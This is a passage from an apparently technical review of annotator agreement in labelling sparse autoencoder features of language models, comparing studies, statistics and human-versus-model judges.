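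*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* also reports only one answer per feature, because its two raters judged each feature together. They inspected 30 random live features from each of the 12 layers of GPT-2 Small and called 80% interpretable on average, with a range of 60% to 97% across layers. With 360 features, the standard error of that average from sampling features is about 2 points. The 20-point gap between Elhage and colleagues' annotators is ten times as large. If annotators of attention features differ by a similar amount, the choice of annotators adds much more uncertainty than the choice of features. Joint judgments hide this uncertainty because the raters settle any disagreement before recording an answer.

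A modest overlap between raters' lists would have been enough to measure agreement in these studies. If each of the five Pythia raters had also judged 10 features from another rater's list, 50 features would have had two independent judgments, for a third more work. If the raters agreed on about 80% of them, the standard error of that figure would be about 6 percentage points.

### Two annotators on the same 40 features

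*From Input to Output* does include independent judgments of the same features. It presents an automated agent that writes a three-part explanation of each feature: what activates it, which output tokens it promotes, and how the two are connected. For example, a feature might activate on words about cats and promote words such as "cute" and "lovely".

To check the agent's work, two researchers with experience of sparse autoencoders judged its explanations of 40 features from Gemma 2 2B. Neither saw the other's answers or the automated scores. They rated each explanation's plausibility from 1 to 5 and classified the relation between input and output as *Equivalent* (the same concept), *Shift* (different concepts with an identifiable link, as in the cat example) or *Break* (no coherent link).

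Agreement was high for plausibility, with a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.841 and a rank correlation of 0.865 between the two sets of ratings. When the researchers counted a rating of 4 or 5 as a pass, the annotators gave the same verdict on 37 of the 40 features, with a kappa of 0.826. They agreed less often on the relation category, choosing the same one for 28 features, with a kappa of 0.576.

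With only 40 features, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at about 0.38 to 0.78 for the kappa on relation categories and about 0.64 to 1 for the kappa on pass verdicts. Still, the difference between the two tasks is unlikely to be due to chance. The annotators disagreed on 12 features for relation categories and 3 for pass verdicts, and an exact test for paired data gives a p-value between 0.004 and 0.035, depending on how many features they disagreed about in both tasks.

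The published figures also show that the two annotators used the three categories in different proportions, which may help explain why they disagreed about categories. Raw agreement of 0.70 and a kappa of 0.576 imply chance agreement of $(0.70 - 0.576)/(1 - 0.576)$, or about 0.29. If the annotators had used the categories in the same proportions, chance agreement would have been at least one third.

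The sample of 40 features is small enough to work out which patterns of answers fit these figures. If the figures are exact, one annotator chose the same category in all 12 disagreements, and the other chose one particular alternative in 11 of them. For example, kappa matches the published value if one annotator used the three categories 20, 8 and 12 times and the other used them 8, 19 and 13 times. Nearly all the disagreements were therefore between the same two categories. Random carelessness would have produced disagreements in both directions. A clearer rule for separating those two categories might have resolved most of the disagreements.

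The agreement figures don't show which categories the annotators disagreed about, and this matters for one of the paper's main findings. Among features with reliable descriptions of both input and output, a language model classified 70.7% as Shift or Break, meaning they promote something other than what activates them. If the annotators disagreed about where Equivalent ends, replacing one with the other would change the share of Shift or Break in the sample of 40 by almost 30 points, but the share would hardly change if they disagreed about the boundary between Shift and Break.

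Agreement was probably easier to reach than in ordinary labelling because the annotators judged explanations the agent had already written instead of writing their own. Two people can both find "words about cats" plausible even if, working alone, one would have written "pets" and the other "kittens". Both annotators were also specialists, which probably helped. Most studies in this field use researchers as annotators, often the authors themselves, but *Sparse Feature Circuits* used crowdworkers.

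The choice of features also affected the result. The researchers selected the 40 features to cover five layers and low, middle and high automated scores, so the annotators judged both good and bad explanations. The kappa on pass verdicts implies that the more common verdict made up roughly two thirds of the total. If it had made up 90% and raw agreement had still been 92.5%, kappa would have been about 0.58 instead of 0.826.

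The annotators also separately rated how well each explanation described the feature's input and its output. Rating the input description is the closest of their tasks to judging an ordinary feature label, but the paper reports no agreement figure for it.

Agreement on text features may also not carry over to image models. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that images lack ready-made units, such as tokens, to which people can attach a meaning. They also criticise the common practice of showing people only images that activate a feature above some cut-off, arguing that a small change in the cut-off can replace many of the images and make the feature appear to mean something different. If so, two annotators who retrieve their own examples could disagree even if they would interpret any given image the same way.

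Zhou and colleagues tested this argument on artificial two-dimensional data and found a mild effect. When they raised the average activation from 7 to 7.08, about 3.5% of the distribution changed under a hard cut-off. Under their alternative, which gives more weight to stronger activations without excluding weaker ones, 1.9% changed.

### The designs compared

The table lists the six studies with human ratings. "Not possible" means that agreement can't be calculated because the study's design gives no pairs of independent judgments.

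| Study | What people judged | Annotators | Judgments per item | Agreement on the same item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elhage and colleagues | 660 neurons, interpretable or not | 3 | Not stated | Not given with the results |
| Bricken and colleagues | 412 activation intervals from 162 features and neurons, scored 0 to 14 | 1 | 1 | Not possible |
| *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* | 342 features, Yes/Maybe/No | 5 for one model, 7 for the other | 1 | Not possible |
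| JumpReLU comparison | Features from 81 autoencoders (405 judgments), Yes/Maybe/No | 5 | Not stated, probably 1 | Not given with the results |
| *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* | 420 features, interpretable or not | 2, working together | 1 joint judgment | Not possible |
| *From Input to Output* | Machine-written explanations of 40 features | 2 | 2 | Plausibility: weighted kappa 0.841. Pass or fail: 92.5%, kappa 0.826. Relation category: 70%, kappa 0.576 |

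None of these results estimates how often two people would write equivalent labels for the same feature. The closest evidence is in *From Input to Output*, which reports how much two specialists agreed on the plausibility of explanations written for them. Elhage and colleagues found that annotators with the same written instructions can differ by a factor of two in how many units they accept, but the units were neurons, which tend to be harder to interpret than features.

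Samples of 40 features are also too small for most comparisons between studies. Suppose annotators agree on 70% of features in one dictionary and 80% in another. Researchers would need about 290 features from each dictionary, with two independent judgments of each feature, to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level.

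## Why annotators give the same feature different labels

### Texts the annotator never sees

Annotators sometimes disagree because they have read different texts. An annotator who read only the strongest activations of the Golden Gate Bridge feature would probably name the bridge, while one who also read the weak ones might write "San Francisco landmarks". Showing both annotators the same texts, sampled from the full activation range, removes this cause of disagreement. Kim and colleagues divided each feature's activating texts into four groups by strength and showed annotators five from each.

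Even that sample contains only texts that activate the feature, so it leaves out similar texts that don't. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* defines a feature's sensitivity as the probability that it activates on texts similar to its activating examples. The paper gives the example of a watermelon feature that activates on one text about a variety that sells for $600 and another about a woman who craved watermelon while pregnant. An annotator would naturally label the feature "watermelon", but these texts don't show whether it also activates on a sorbet recipe that lists watermelon.

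To estimate sensitivity, the researchers gave a language model 15 activating texts for a feature and asked it for ten new texts of the same kind. They didn't describe the feature, so a bad label could not affect the result. The main test covered 2,061 features from a dictionary of about a million, trained on Gemma 2 2B. Automated interpretability scores were at least 0.9 for 1,347 features. Of these, 82 (6%) activated on half or fewer of the new texts, including 23 that activated on a fifth or fewer.

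These results depend on the new texts closely resembling the features' activating examples. To check this, human annotators compared 102 texts with the examples, without knowing where each text came from. They rated 79% of the 62 new texts that had failed to activate a feature "indistinguishable" from the examples, compared with 83% of the 24 texts that had activated it. They rated all 16 texts written for unrelated features "weakly related" or "unrelated", so they weren't calling every text similar. At least one annotator was an author of the study, though the blinding reduces the risk of bias.

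The 6% figure covers only the features left after the researchers excluded nearly 8,000 of their initial 10,000. The excluded features activated too rarely or stopped activating when the example texts were shortened. Features that need a longer context are probably harder to label from snippets, and the study provides little evidence about them. Average sensitivity also fell as dictionaries grew, from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 with a million. Annotators of large dictionaries will therefore see more features that are selective in ways the dashboard doesn't show. Some annotators may guess at the restriction while others ignore it.

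### Features that fit more than one label

A feature may respond to several unrelated things. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) imagine one that activates on mentions of both Socrates and Los Angeles. If 10% of its activating texts are about Los Angeles, an annotator who reads 20 of them at random has a 12% chance of seeing no Los Angeles text, and one who reads five has a 59% chance. Even if two annotators read the same 20 texts, including two about Los Angeles, one might mention the city in the label and the other might dismiss those two texts as noise.

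Zhang and Wang's measurements suggest that the most active features are slightly harder to describe. For each feature, one language model wrote an explanation and another used it to rank three texts by how strongly they activated the feature. The ranking was completely right 61.8% of the time for the quarter of features with the largest share of total activation, and 64.1% of the time for the rest. Guessing would succeed 17% of the time. The gap is small and appeared in 65% of the autoencoders. A wrong ranking can also result from a poor explanation of a feature with only one meaning.

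Annotators can give a feature broader or narrower labels even when it has a single clear pattern. One of the experts in Kim and colleagues' case studies compared two features of Gemma 2 9B. Feature 13143 activated on words beginning with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", while feature 13256 activated only on "state". Someone who read only the texts for feature 13143 could reasonably label it "words beginning with 'sta'". That label is too broad, but an annotator would have to notice that "state" was missing from the texts to realize this.

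Language models also seem prone to writing labels that are too broad. In early trials for the sensitivity study, adding an automated description to the prompt made the new texts less likely to activate the feature. The researchers read some of these texts and concluded that the descriptions were sometimes too general.

Annotators can also differ over whether to describe what activates a feature or what the feature does to the model's output. Zhang and Wang found two features of Pythia-160M for which this choice matters. Feature 41902 activates around "the", and feature 46571 activates around possessives such as "whose". In one sample they activated 316 and 57 times, and only 7 of those activations coincided. But their directions are similar (cosine 0.74), and adding either direction to the model's activations raised the score of the same test word by a similar amount. An annotator who relied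 on activating texts would give the features different labels, while one who relied on their effects might give them the same one.

### Different standards and different knowledge

Annotators may agree about a feature's pattern but disagree about whether it is clear enough. For example, one of Elhage and colleagues' annotators accepted half as many ordinary neurons as the others. Kim and colleagues observed a similar difference among three researchers with one to three years' experience of interpretability. Each spent about two hours sorting features from a dictionary of 16,384 into the five categories of explanation quality. They assigned a final category by hand to 88, 85 and 106 features, and a classifier trained on each person's answers labelled the rest.

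The experts disagreed mainly about where to draw the line between "well explained" and "activates on texts with nothing in common". Feature 582 shows how the label can depend on how many mismatches a standard allows. One expert rejected the explanation "careful examination of records" because several texts did not fit it. Kim and colleagues' definition of a well-explained feature allows no mismatches, while Elhage and colleagues' rule, under which a pattern had to cover 80% of the examples, would allow four in 20 texts.

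The kappas for the three pairs of experts ranged from 0.481 to 0.663. These are rough estimates because, judging from the published totals, the pairs had only 16, 18 and 25 hand-labelled features in common. The classifiers then magnified small differences between the experts. The experts assigned 3, 6 and 4 features by hand to the category for explanations that miss a surface pattern, and after automatic labelling it contained 70, 1,187 and 820.

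Annotators' knowledge matters when a feature's pattern belongs to a specialised subject. Feature 3588 activates on texts containing double dollar signs, "aligned" and "theta". A reader who knows LaTeX, a system for typesetting mathematics, will recognise these as markup for equations, but other readers may not. Even specialists may notice some patterns more easily than others; one of Kim and colleagues' experts remarked that surface patterns were easier to overlook than patterns of meaning.

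All three experts already knew sparse autoencoders, so their disagreements don't show how a newcomer's labels would differ. *Dealing with Disagreements* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) reviews evidence from other kinds of labelling. In one study, people from the communities discussed in gang-related tweets drew on their own experience and labelled the tweets differently from graduate students. In another, feminist and anti-racist activists systematically disagreed with crowdworkers about hate speech. These tasks rely heavily on social knowledge, so the effect of expertise may be smaller for a feature that responds to plural nouns.

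### Reading a machine-written explanation first

Anchoring is the tendency for a judgment to stay close to whatever information came first. Kim and colleagues' interface could anchor annotators because it shows explanations from three language models alongside the activating texts. A program splits the explanations into phrases, groups similar phrases, and displays one representative phrase from each group. Darker shading marks groups on which more of the models agree.

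Two of the experts read the activating texts first, formed a hypothesis and then consulted the groups, while the third read the groups first. For feature 10361, this third expert saw the phrase "missing", searched the texts for that idea, found few matches and decided that the explanation needed revision. On a later reading, the expert noticed that the texts expressed the idea in other words, such as "citation omitted", and changed the verdict to "well explained". The expert reversed two other verdicts in the same way.

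The groups also influenced an expert who read the texts first. That expert found no pattern in the texts for feature 582, so they took "careful examination of records" from the groups as a hypothesis, checked it against the texts, and rejected it. Numerical scores had much less influence. Two experts largely ignored them, and the third consulted them but never changed a judgment because of them.

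Kim and colleagues conclude that annotators should read the texts before the explanations. The advice is sensible, but the evidence for anchoring is three reversals by one person, with no comparison condition. That person might have overlooked "citation omitted" even without seeing the explanation first. The other two experts may also have sometimes been anchored without noticing. A stronger test would randomize, for each feature and annotator, whether the explanation appears before or after the texts. The interface also goes against the advice when experts compare two features, because it shows the highest-scoring explanation above each feature's texts. Kim and colleagues intended this explanation as a starting point for interpretation.

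Anchoring lowers agreement if only some annotators read the explanation first. If they all do, it can raise agreement without making the labels more accurate. Two people who searched for the word "missing" might both have rejected a good explanation of feature 10361.

### One label for many features

Annotators also give different features the same label, which *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* calls descriptive collision. The paper examines 722 features from Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M, using labels published by the *Sparse Feature Circuits* team. The 722 features have only 235 distinct labels, and 101 features are labeled "plural nouns".

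The paper measures how well a label identifies a feature in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question that splits the possibilities in half. Suppose someone picks one of $N$ features at random and reveals only its label:

- Before hearing the label, a listener faces $N$ equally likely features, which is an uncertainty of $\log_2 N$ bits.
- If $n_a$ features have the label $a$, hearing it leaves $n_a$ equally likely features, or $\log_2 n_a$ bits.
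- The listener hears label $a$ with probability $n_a/N$, so the average uncertainty left is $\sum_a \frac{n_a}{N}\log_2 n_a$.

The information that the label provides is the difference between the uncertainty before and after:

$$I = \log_2 N - \sum_a \frac{n_a}{N}\log_2 n_a$$

If two of four features are labelled "plural nouns" and the other two have unique labels, the uncertainty about which feature is meant starts at 2 bits. Half the time, the label leaves two candidates, or 1 bit, so on average 0.5 bits remain and the labels provide 1.5. For the 722 features, the uncertainty starts at 9.50 bits and the labels provide 6.65. The remaining 2.85 bits equal the uncertainty of choosing among about seven equally likely features. The 101 features labelled "plural nouns" account for $\frac{101}{722}\log_2 101$, or 0.93 bits, about a third of what remains.

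The usual prediction tests won't detect the problem, because "plural nouns" could do well on them for all 101 features. The paper proposes testing instead whether a label separates a feature's texts from those of a similar feature, but it doesn't run this test. The annotator seems to have known that some labels were incomplete, since 39 of the 70 features with side notes have qualifications in them such as "mostly" or "except".

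The paper has a single author and does not account for 24 entries in its source data. It reports 470 features from Gemma and 277 from Pythia, 747 in total, and mentions one duplicate. The unexplained entries could not change the main result much: depending on their labels, the share of features with a repeated label would be between about 79% and 86%, instead of the reported 82.1%.

A more serious objection is that the paper counts identical labels in different layers as collisions. Each layer has its own autoencoder, and anyone who looks up a feature normally knows which layer it came from. Of the 106 labels used more than once, 60 appear in at least two layers. The 101 "plural nouns" features come from 18 combinations of layer and model component (the paper's text calls these layers, but its table explains the count). That is an average of 5.6 features per combination, or 2.8 if both models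 contributed to every combination. Knowing a feature's layer and component would therefore remove much of the ambiguity, but not all. For instance, all ten features labelled "she" come from one combination.

The choice of features also increases repetition among the labels. The 15 most common labels all concern singular and plural forms, gendered words or verbs, and they cover 326 of the 722 features. This suggests that the features were collected largely around grammatical tasks, such as making a verb agree with its subject. Features that matter for such a task will often respond to plural nouns, so their labels will repeat more often than those of features drawn at random. The paper predicts that labels written by language models will repeat at least as often as these, but it includes no measurement of this.

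The count is too low in one respect, because it treats labels as different unless their wording is identical. "Promotes plural verbs", "predicts plural verbs" and "promotes plural verb forms" seem to mean the same thing, but they are counted as three labels, covering 41 features in all. The exact percentages are therefore a poor guide to other dictionaries, but the basic finding that a label of two or three words often fails to identify a feature still holds. A project that encouraged broad labels could increase agreement between annotators while making its features harder to tell apart.

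### Disagreement as error and as information

Some annotation projects treat disagreement as error and try to remove it with clearer instructions, more training or a majority vote, while others treat it as information and keep every answer. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) argues that the right approach depends on how subjective the task is. Counting how often a name appears in a document has one right answer, so any disagreement is a mistake. Guidelines can define what to look for in an image, but reasonable people may still disagree about an unclear image. Judging whether language is sexist depends on personal experience and beliefs, so a study should record the differences between annotators.

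Kraus and Kroll also warn against pursuing agreement for its own sake. They retell the story of a television violence study whose researchers wrote detailed rules to make coders agree. The coders did agree, but the rules put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as a crime series full of fights.

Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues object to majority voting because it discards minority views that may be consistent and well founded. For the imagined Socrates and Los Angeles feature, if two annotators ignored Los Angeles and one included it, a vote would discard the only complete label.

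Unlike hate speech, sparse autoencoder features let researchers test many competing labels by running new text through the model. If one annotator writes "watermelon" and another writes "melons", a few sentences about cantaloupes may show which label fits better. Disagreement about what activates a feature is therefore often a correctable error, even when it shows researchers which texts to test. But running more text cannot settle whether a pattern is clear enough to call interpretable, or whether the texts that activate a feature are offensive.

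The statistical approach of Chew and colleagues can separate passing mistakes from stable differences in interpretation, which the earlier model of ratings combined in its leftover term, $E_{ij}$. Applied to ratings of features, it splits that term in two and leaves the rest unchanged:

$$y_{ijt} = \mu + F_i + A_j + D_{ij} + e_{ijt}$$

$D_{ij}$ is annotator $j$'s lasting view of feature $i$, and $e_{ijt}$ is whatever affected the rating only on occasion $t$. In the earlier example, the leftover variance was 200. Suppose every annotator rated every feature twice, and the squared difference between an annotator's two ratings of a feature averaged 300. Each difference contains two independent values of $e$, so the variance of $e$ is half of 300, which is 150. The remaining 50 is the variance of $D$. Reducing fatigue and carelessness would lower only the variance of $e$.

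Free-text labels have no numerical scale, but annotators can review one another's labels and accept or reject them. With $p$ as the probability that reviewer $k$ accepts the label that writer $j$ gave to feature $i$, the model is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha + f_i + w_j + r_k + c_{jk}$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the overall acceptance rate, $f_i$ is how readily reviewers accept labels for this feature, $w_j$ is how acceptable this writer's labels generally are, and $r_k$ is how lenient this reviewer is. $c_{jk}$ is how much more or less often this reviewer accepts this writer's labels than the other terms predict. Disagreement comes mainly from features that are difficult for everyone if $f_i$ varies most, and from lasting differences between people if $r_k$ and $c_{jk}$ vary most.

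Chew and colleagues tested their model on a task unrelated to sparse autoencoders. Four annotators judged whether one sentence followed from the other in 500 pairs and explained their answers. Two months later, they reviewed everyone's answers, including their own, without knowing who had written them. Acceptance varied most between reviewers (standard deviation 1.08), followed by items (0.97), combinations of writer and reviewer (0.48), and writers (0.13). A typical reviewer would accept about 91% of answers to a typical item, and a reviewer one standard deviation stricter would accept about 76%.

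Chew and colleagues conclude that stable individual differences describe this task better than a single shared truth does. The evidence for this is moderate. Items varied almost as much as reviewers, and with only four reviewers, the estimate of how much they vary is uncertain. In four of the 16 combinations of writer and reviewer, people also reviewed their own answers, so a tendency to accept one's own work could explain part of the variation in $c_{jk}$. Chew and colleagues acknowledge that a stable pattern doesn't prove that several readings are valid, since two annotators may agree because they use the same shortcut.

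To apply this model to sparse autoencoder features, researchers would need annotators to label the same features independently, then review all the labels after enough time to forget who wrote each one. Four annotators labeling 100 features would produce 400 labels and up to 1,600 reviews. At 50 seconds per review, about the pace of Kim and colleagues' experts when judging explanations, each person would spend between five and six hours reviewing. Having annotators review their own labels is especially useful because a label that its writer later rejects was probably a mistake, as with the expert who changed the verdict on feature 10361. A label that its writer still defends after seeing the alternatives is more likely to reflect a real difference in interpretation, which can help researchers choose new texts to run through the language model.

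## Testing annotators by prediction, and comparing them with language models

Researchers can check an annotator's predictions about a feature against its recorded activations, so they can score one annotator without a second for comparison. A rating of how clear the feature is has no right answer, so two annotators who disagree about it have no way to settle the disagreement.

### Finding the intruder

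Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, use a test called intruder detection. It is based on an older test in which people look for the word that doesn't belong in a list. One round works as follows:

1. A program picks a feature and one tenth of its activations, such as the strongest tenth.
2. It draws four texts from that tenth, each 32 tokens long, and highlights the tokens that activate the feature.
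3. It draws a fifth text, the intruder, which activates other features but not this one. It highlights random tokens in the intruder, about as many as in the other texts.
4. The annotator reads all five texts and says which is the intruder.

A feature's score is the share of correct answers, averaged over the ten activation ranges. Someone who guesses will be right 20% of the time. The annotator never writes a label. Paulo and Belrose call a feature interpretable if a person can tell activating texts from non-activating ones, even if they can't put the meaning into words.

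They did the annotation themselves, on 105 features from four layers of the small language model SmolLM2 135M, usually with 10 to 20 rounds per feature. They found the intruder 64% of the time, and 78% in the highest activation ranges. A third of the features scored above 80%, and one in seven below 30%. Scores that low are compatible with guessing, since someone who guesses in 15 rounds will get at least four right (27%) about a third of the time.

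People who didn't design the test might have done worse. Paulo and Belrose also saw each feature many times, so they could have learned its pattern, although they mixed the features to limit this.

On 40 of the features, the scores of two human annotators had a correlation of 0.87. Each score came from only three to five rounds, so this is surprisingly high. Suppose the features' true accuracies average 0.64 with a standard deviation of 0.25. The variance due to luck in $n$ rounds is then

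$$\frac{0.64 \times 0.36 - 0.25^2}{n} = \frac{0.168}{n}$$

If two equally skilled annotators each did four rounds on different texts, the expected correlation between their scores would be $0.0625/(0.0625 + 0.042)$, or 0.60. The higher figure is easier to explain if both annotators saw the same texts. In that case, it partly reflects which rounds were easy and is weaker evidence of how well a feature's score would be reproduced on new texts.

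### Choosing between two images

Prediction tests of this kind are older than sparse autoencoders for language models. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested 767 randomly selected units from nine image models. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it least, then chose which of two new images would activate it more, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

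Each crowdworker completed practice trials and then 40 real ones, with five obvious trials mixed in to catch people who weren't paying attention. Thirty people judged each unit. About 76,000 of the more than 130,000 responses passed all the quality checks. Accuracy was around 80% for every model, and larger or newer models were no easier to interpret than one from almost a decade earlier.

An accuracy of 80% with two options is less impressive than it would be with five. A simple correction assumes that the annotator either knows the answer, with probability $k$, or guesses among $m$ options. Accuracy is then $a = k + (1-k)/m$, which gives

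$$k = \frac{a - 1/m}{1 - 1/m}$$

This correction has the same form as kappa, with the accuracy expected from guessing in place of chance agreement. It lowers the 80% on images to 60% and the 64% on intruders to 55%, so the gap between the two results shrinks from 16 points to 5. The correction is crude because an annotator with partial knowledge can often rule out some options before guessing.

### How hard the wrong options are

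The image results came from the easiest version of the task, where the two new images were the most and least activating in the whole dataset. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test for two models with slightly less extreme images, from the 99th percentile of activation, and accuracy fell sharply. Units that people understood well in the easy version did not always score higher than others in the harder ones. Changing the incorrect image can therefore change both the average score and which units look most interpretable.

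The same is true of text. One feature in Kim and colleagues' study activates on words beginning with "sta" but not on "state". If four texts contain words such as "station" and "static", an annotator who has noticed the shared letters will find the intruder when the fifth text is about cooking, but will probably fail when it contains "state". Random highlighting may also make some intruders too easy to find. Many features activate on several adjacent tokens, so an annotator could pick out the text with scattered highlights without understanding the feature.

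Paulo and Belrose also tried a much harder intruder, a text that activates the same feature at a different strength. A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, identified it 51% of the time when the other four texts were from the strongest range and the intruder was from the weakest. With the strengths reversed, it did so only about 13% of the time, which is worse than guessing, possibly because weakly activating texts often look unrelated to one another, so any of them can seem like the odd one out.

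When annotators predict from a written label, the wrong options they are shown determine which faults in the label the test can detect. A 2024 post by the research group EleutherAI treats a label as a classifier that sorts texts into activating and non-activating. A good label has high recall (it covers most activating texts) and high precision (few of the texts it covers are non-activating). The post gives the example of a feature that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't", for which the label "the word 'stop'" has high recall but low precision.

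Random non-activating texts rarely expose that fault. If one in 200 of them contains "stop", the label is wrong for only 0.5% of them. It would be wrong for every text in a test that used only non-activating texts containing "stop".

He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAEExplainer*, trained a language model to write feature labels, rewarding it when texts written from a label activated the feature. To compare its labels with those from other methods, they recruited three annotators, who each judged 50 features. For each feature, annotators read a label and two texts, one that strongly activated the feature and one on a similar subject that did not activate it at all, then chose the text they thought more likely to activate it. They didn't know which method had produced each label.

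| Source of the labels | Average correct out of 50 | After correcting for guessing |
|---|---|---|
| SAEExplainer | 43.67 | 75% |
| Claude | 40.67 | 63% |
| GPT | 37.33 | 49% |
| Activation Oracles (another trained explainer) | 31.67 | 27% |
| Neuronpedia's default labels | 31.00 | 24% |

With Neuronpedia's default labels, the annotators got only slightly more than the 25 correct answers expected from guessing. No version of the test used unrelated texts, so it is unclear how much of the difficulty came from the similarity between the texts. The order of the top two is also uncertain, because they differ by only 9 correct answers out of 150, or 6 percentage points, with a standard error of about 4 points if the answers are independent. He and colleagues report only averages, so it is also unclear whether the three annotators found the same features difficult.

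### Whether a model can take the annotator's place

Paulo and Belrose gave the intruder task to Claude Sonnet 3.5, a model from 2024, to check whether a language model could replace human annotators. The model did 50 rounds for each of the 105 features, and its scores had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the humans' scores. The humans usually scored higher, which Paulo and Belrose take as a sign that the model was not relying on convoluted patterns that people can't see. Repeated exposure to each feature may also have helped the humans, whereas the model started every round afresh.

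This result applies to models doing the same task as people. In detection, the most common automated test, a model uses a feature's label to predict which texts will activate the feature. Detection scores correlated at only 0.48 with the human intruder scores. A feature can be easy to recognise from examples and still have a poor label.

A second check shows how much the measured agreement between people and a language model depends on the statistic used. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C²R*, recruited three people on a university campus to check GPT-5-mini as a judge. For each of 30 features, an annotator read activating texts, wrote a description and then predicted which of 15 new texts would activate the feature, making 450 predictions in all. GPT-5-mini made the same predictions from a description written by another language model. On average, the people and GPT-5-mini gave the same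 answer 97.3% of the time, but their scores for the features had a correlation of only 0.74.

Both figures can be correct because the first compares answers and the second compares features. One annotator's match rate was 97.8%, which means 10 different answers out of 450. Whenever the annotator and the model differ, one of them is right, so their scores for that feature move one text apart. If two sets of scores have the same mean and the same standard deviation $\sigma$, and $d$ is the difference between the two scores for a feature, then

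$$r = 1 - \frac{\overline{d^2}}{2\sigma^2}$$

If the 10 differences fall on 10 different features, the average of $d^2$ is 10/30, or 0.33. The correlation would then be 0.98 with a standard deviation of 3 texts out of 15. With a standard deviation of 0.8 texts, it would be 0.74, the same as this annotator's correlation. A spread that small is plausible because average scores in the main experiment were about 0.92 for most types of autoencoder, or nearly 14 of 15 texts, which left little room for features to differ. The same effect lowers kappa when most answers are "Yes".

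The test texts were also easy. In one published example, the feature responds to words for round shapes. Five of the 15 texts mention such shapes, while most of the others are about unrelated subjects, such as the mindset traders need or a news story about Facebook. People and models could agree on nearly all of these texts even if they had described the feature differently.

With a match rate of 97.3%, the average human score could differ from the model's by up to 2.7 percentage points if the disagreements all go in one direction. Four of the five types of autoencoder that Jin and colleagues compared had average scores within 1.2 points of each other. Their check therefore supports their claim that the new training method leaves interpretability roughly unchanged, but it couldn't support a ranking of those four types.

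### When expert explanations scored worse

Parkhamchuk and Payne, in a project from the autumn 2025 cohort of an AI safety research programme, found that explanations by human experts scored well below automated ones. They compared three sources of explanations for 27 features of Gemma 2 2B. The first was Delphi, EleutherAI's labelling software. The second was an AI agent that could test its ideas on new text. The third was a group of interpretability researchers, who could also test new text and could amplify a feature to see how the model's output changed. (The post doesn't say how many researchers took part.)

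Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the automated explanations and applied all the explanations in the tests. Besides detection, the tests included fuzzing, in which the model predicted whether the highlighted tokens in a text were the ones that activated the feature. The embedding score instead measures whether an explanation is closer in meaning to texts that activate the feature than to other texts.

| Explanations from | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average |
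|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% |
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% |

The post's summary gives 58% for the experts and 82% and 84% for the automated methods. That overstates the gap, because 58% is a detection score and the other two are averages. The experts' average is 67.6%, which is still far below both.

Parkhamchuk and Payne argue that the experts' explanations were better but the scoring penalised them. The experts tried to cover weak activations and exceptions, and these qualifications may have confused the model applying them. One example strongly supports this. Delphi's label for feature 1 was "The phrase 'so far'", which scored 97.5% on detection. The experts' label also included "thus far" and "to date", and it scored 59%. Since the longer label covers everything in the shorter one, a careful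 reader should have done about as well with it unless the added phrases were common in the non-activating texts.

Feature 11 is a less clear example. The experts explained it by its effect, saying that it anticipates a next token related to applications, and scored 55% against Delphi's 85.5%. Their explanation may be true, but it gives a reader less help with the task, which was to recognise the texts that activate the feature. The low score is a fair measure of how well the explanation predicts those texts, but not of whether it is correct.

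The small gap in embedding scores suggests that the experts had generally identified the right subject. However, Parkhamchuk and Payne judged the experts' explanations superior by criteria they had set themselves, and the experts had written to meet those criteria. Researchers could test whether the explanations or the scorer were at fault by giving both sets of explanations to new human readers and asking them to predict activations on the same texts.

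### Human judgment as the standard or as one instrument

Paulo and Belrose consider human evaluation "the gold standard for interpretability" and accept language models as judges only as far as the models' judgments correlate strongly with people's. This is because interpretability concerns what people can understand. A feature that follows a rule only a model can detect is predictable but not interpretable to a person.

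Treating labels as classifiers, as EleutherAI does, leads to a different view, in which the recorded activations are the standard and human judgment is one fallible measure among several. Comparing people's judgments with the activations can reveal mistakes. For instance, one of Kim and colleagues' experts rejected an explanation because they had overlooked "citation omitted" in the texts.

The two positions lead to different conclusions from the same result. Suppose people found 64% of the intruders in a set of features and a newer model found 90%. If human judgment is the standard, the model is a poor judge because it makes the features look more interpretable than they are to people. If prediction is the standard, the model has found patterns that people missed, and its labels may be more useful than theirs.

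Whether people or models should take the test depends on the claim. To show that people can understand a dictionary's features, a study needs to test people, preferably ones who didn't build the dictionary. Showing that a particular label is true requires checking it against the recorded activations, and human approval of the label adds little. Even then, a person or model has to apply the label, so the score measures the label and its reader together. To separate the two, a study would need people and models to each write labels, and then people and models to each predict from both sets, with the same features and texts throughout. The studies described here cover all four combinations of writer and reader, but they use different features and tests, so their scores can't be compared directly.

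### Repeated runs are not independent annotators

Running a language model ten times costs little, but averaging the runs reduces error less than averaging ten independent annotators, because the runs share whatever is peculiar to that model. In the earlier model of ratings, the error variance had three parts: 100 for an annotator's general leniency, 50 for an annotator's lasting view of particular features, and 150 for influences that change from one occasion to the next. Averaging ten independent annotators divides all three parts by ten, leaving an error variance of 30. Averaging ten runs of one language model divides only the last part, leaving $100 + 50 + 15 = 165$.

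Agreement between runs of the same model is also misleading. With a variance of 300 between features, the correlation between two different annotators would be $300/500 = 0.60$. Between two runs it would be $350/500 = 0.70$, because the model misreads some features the same way in both runs, which counts as agreement. If the model's settings made it give the same answer every time, the correlation would be 1 and the second run would add no information.

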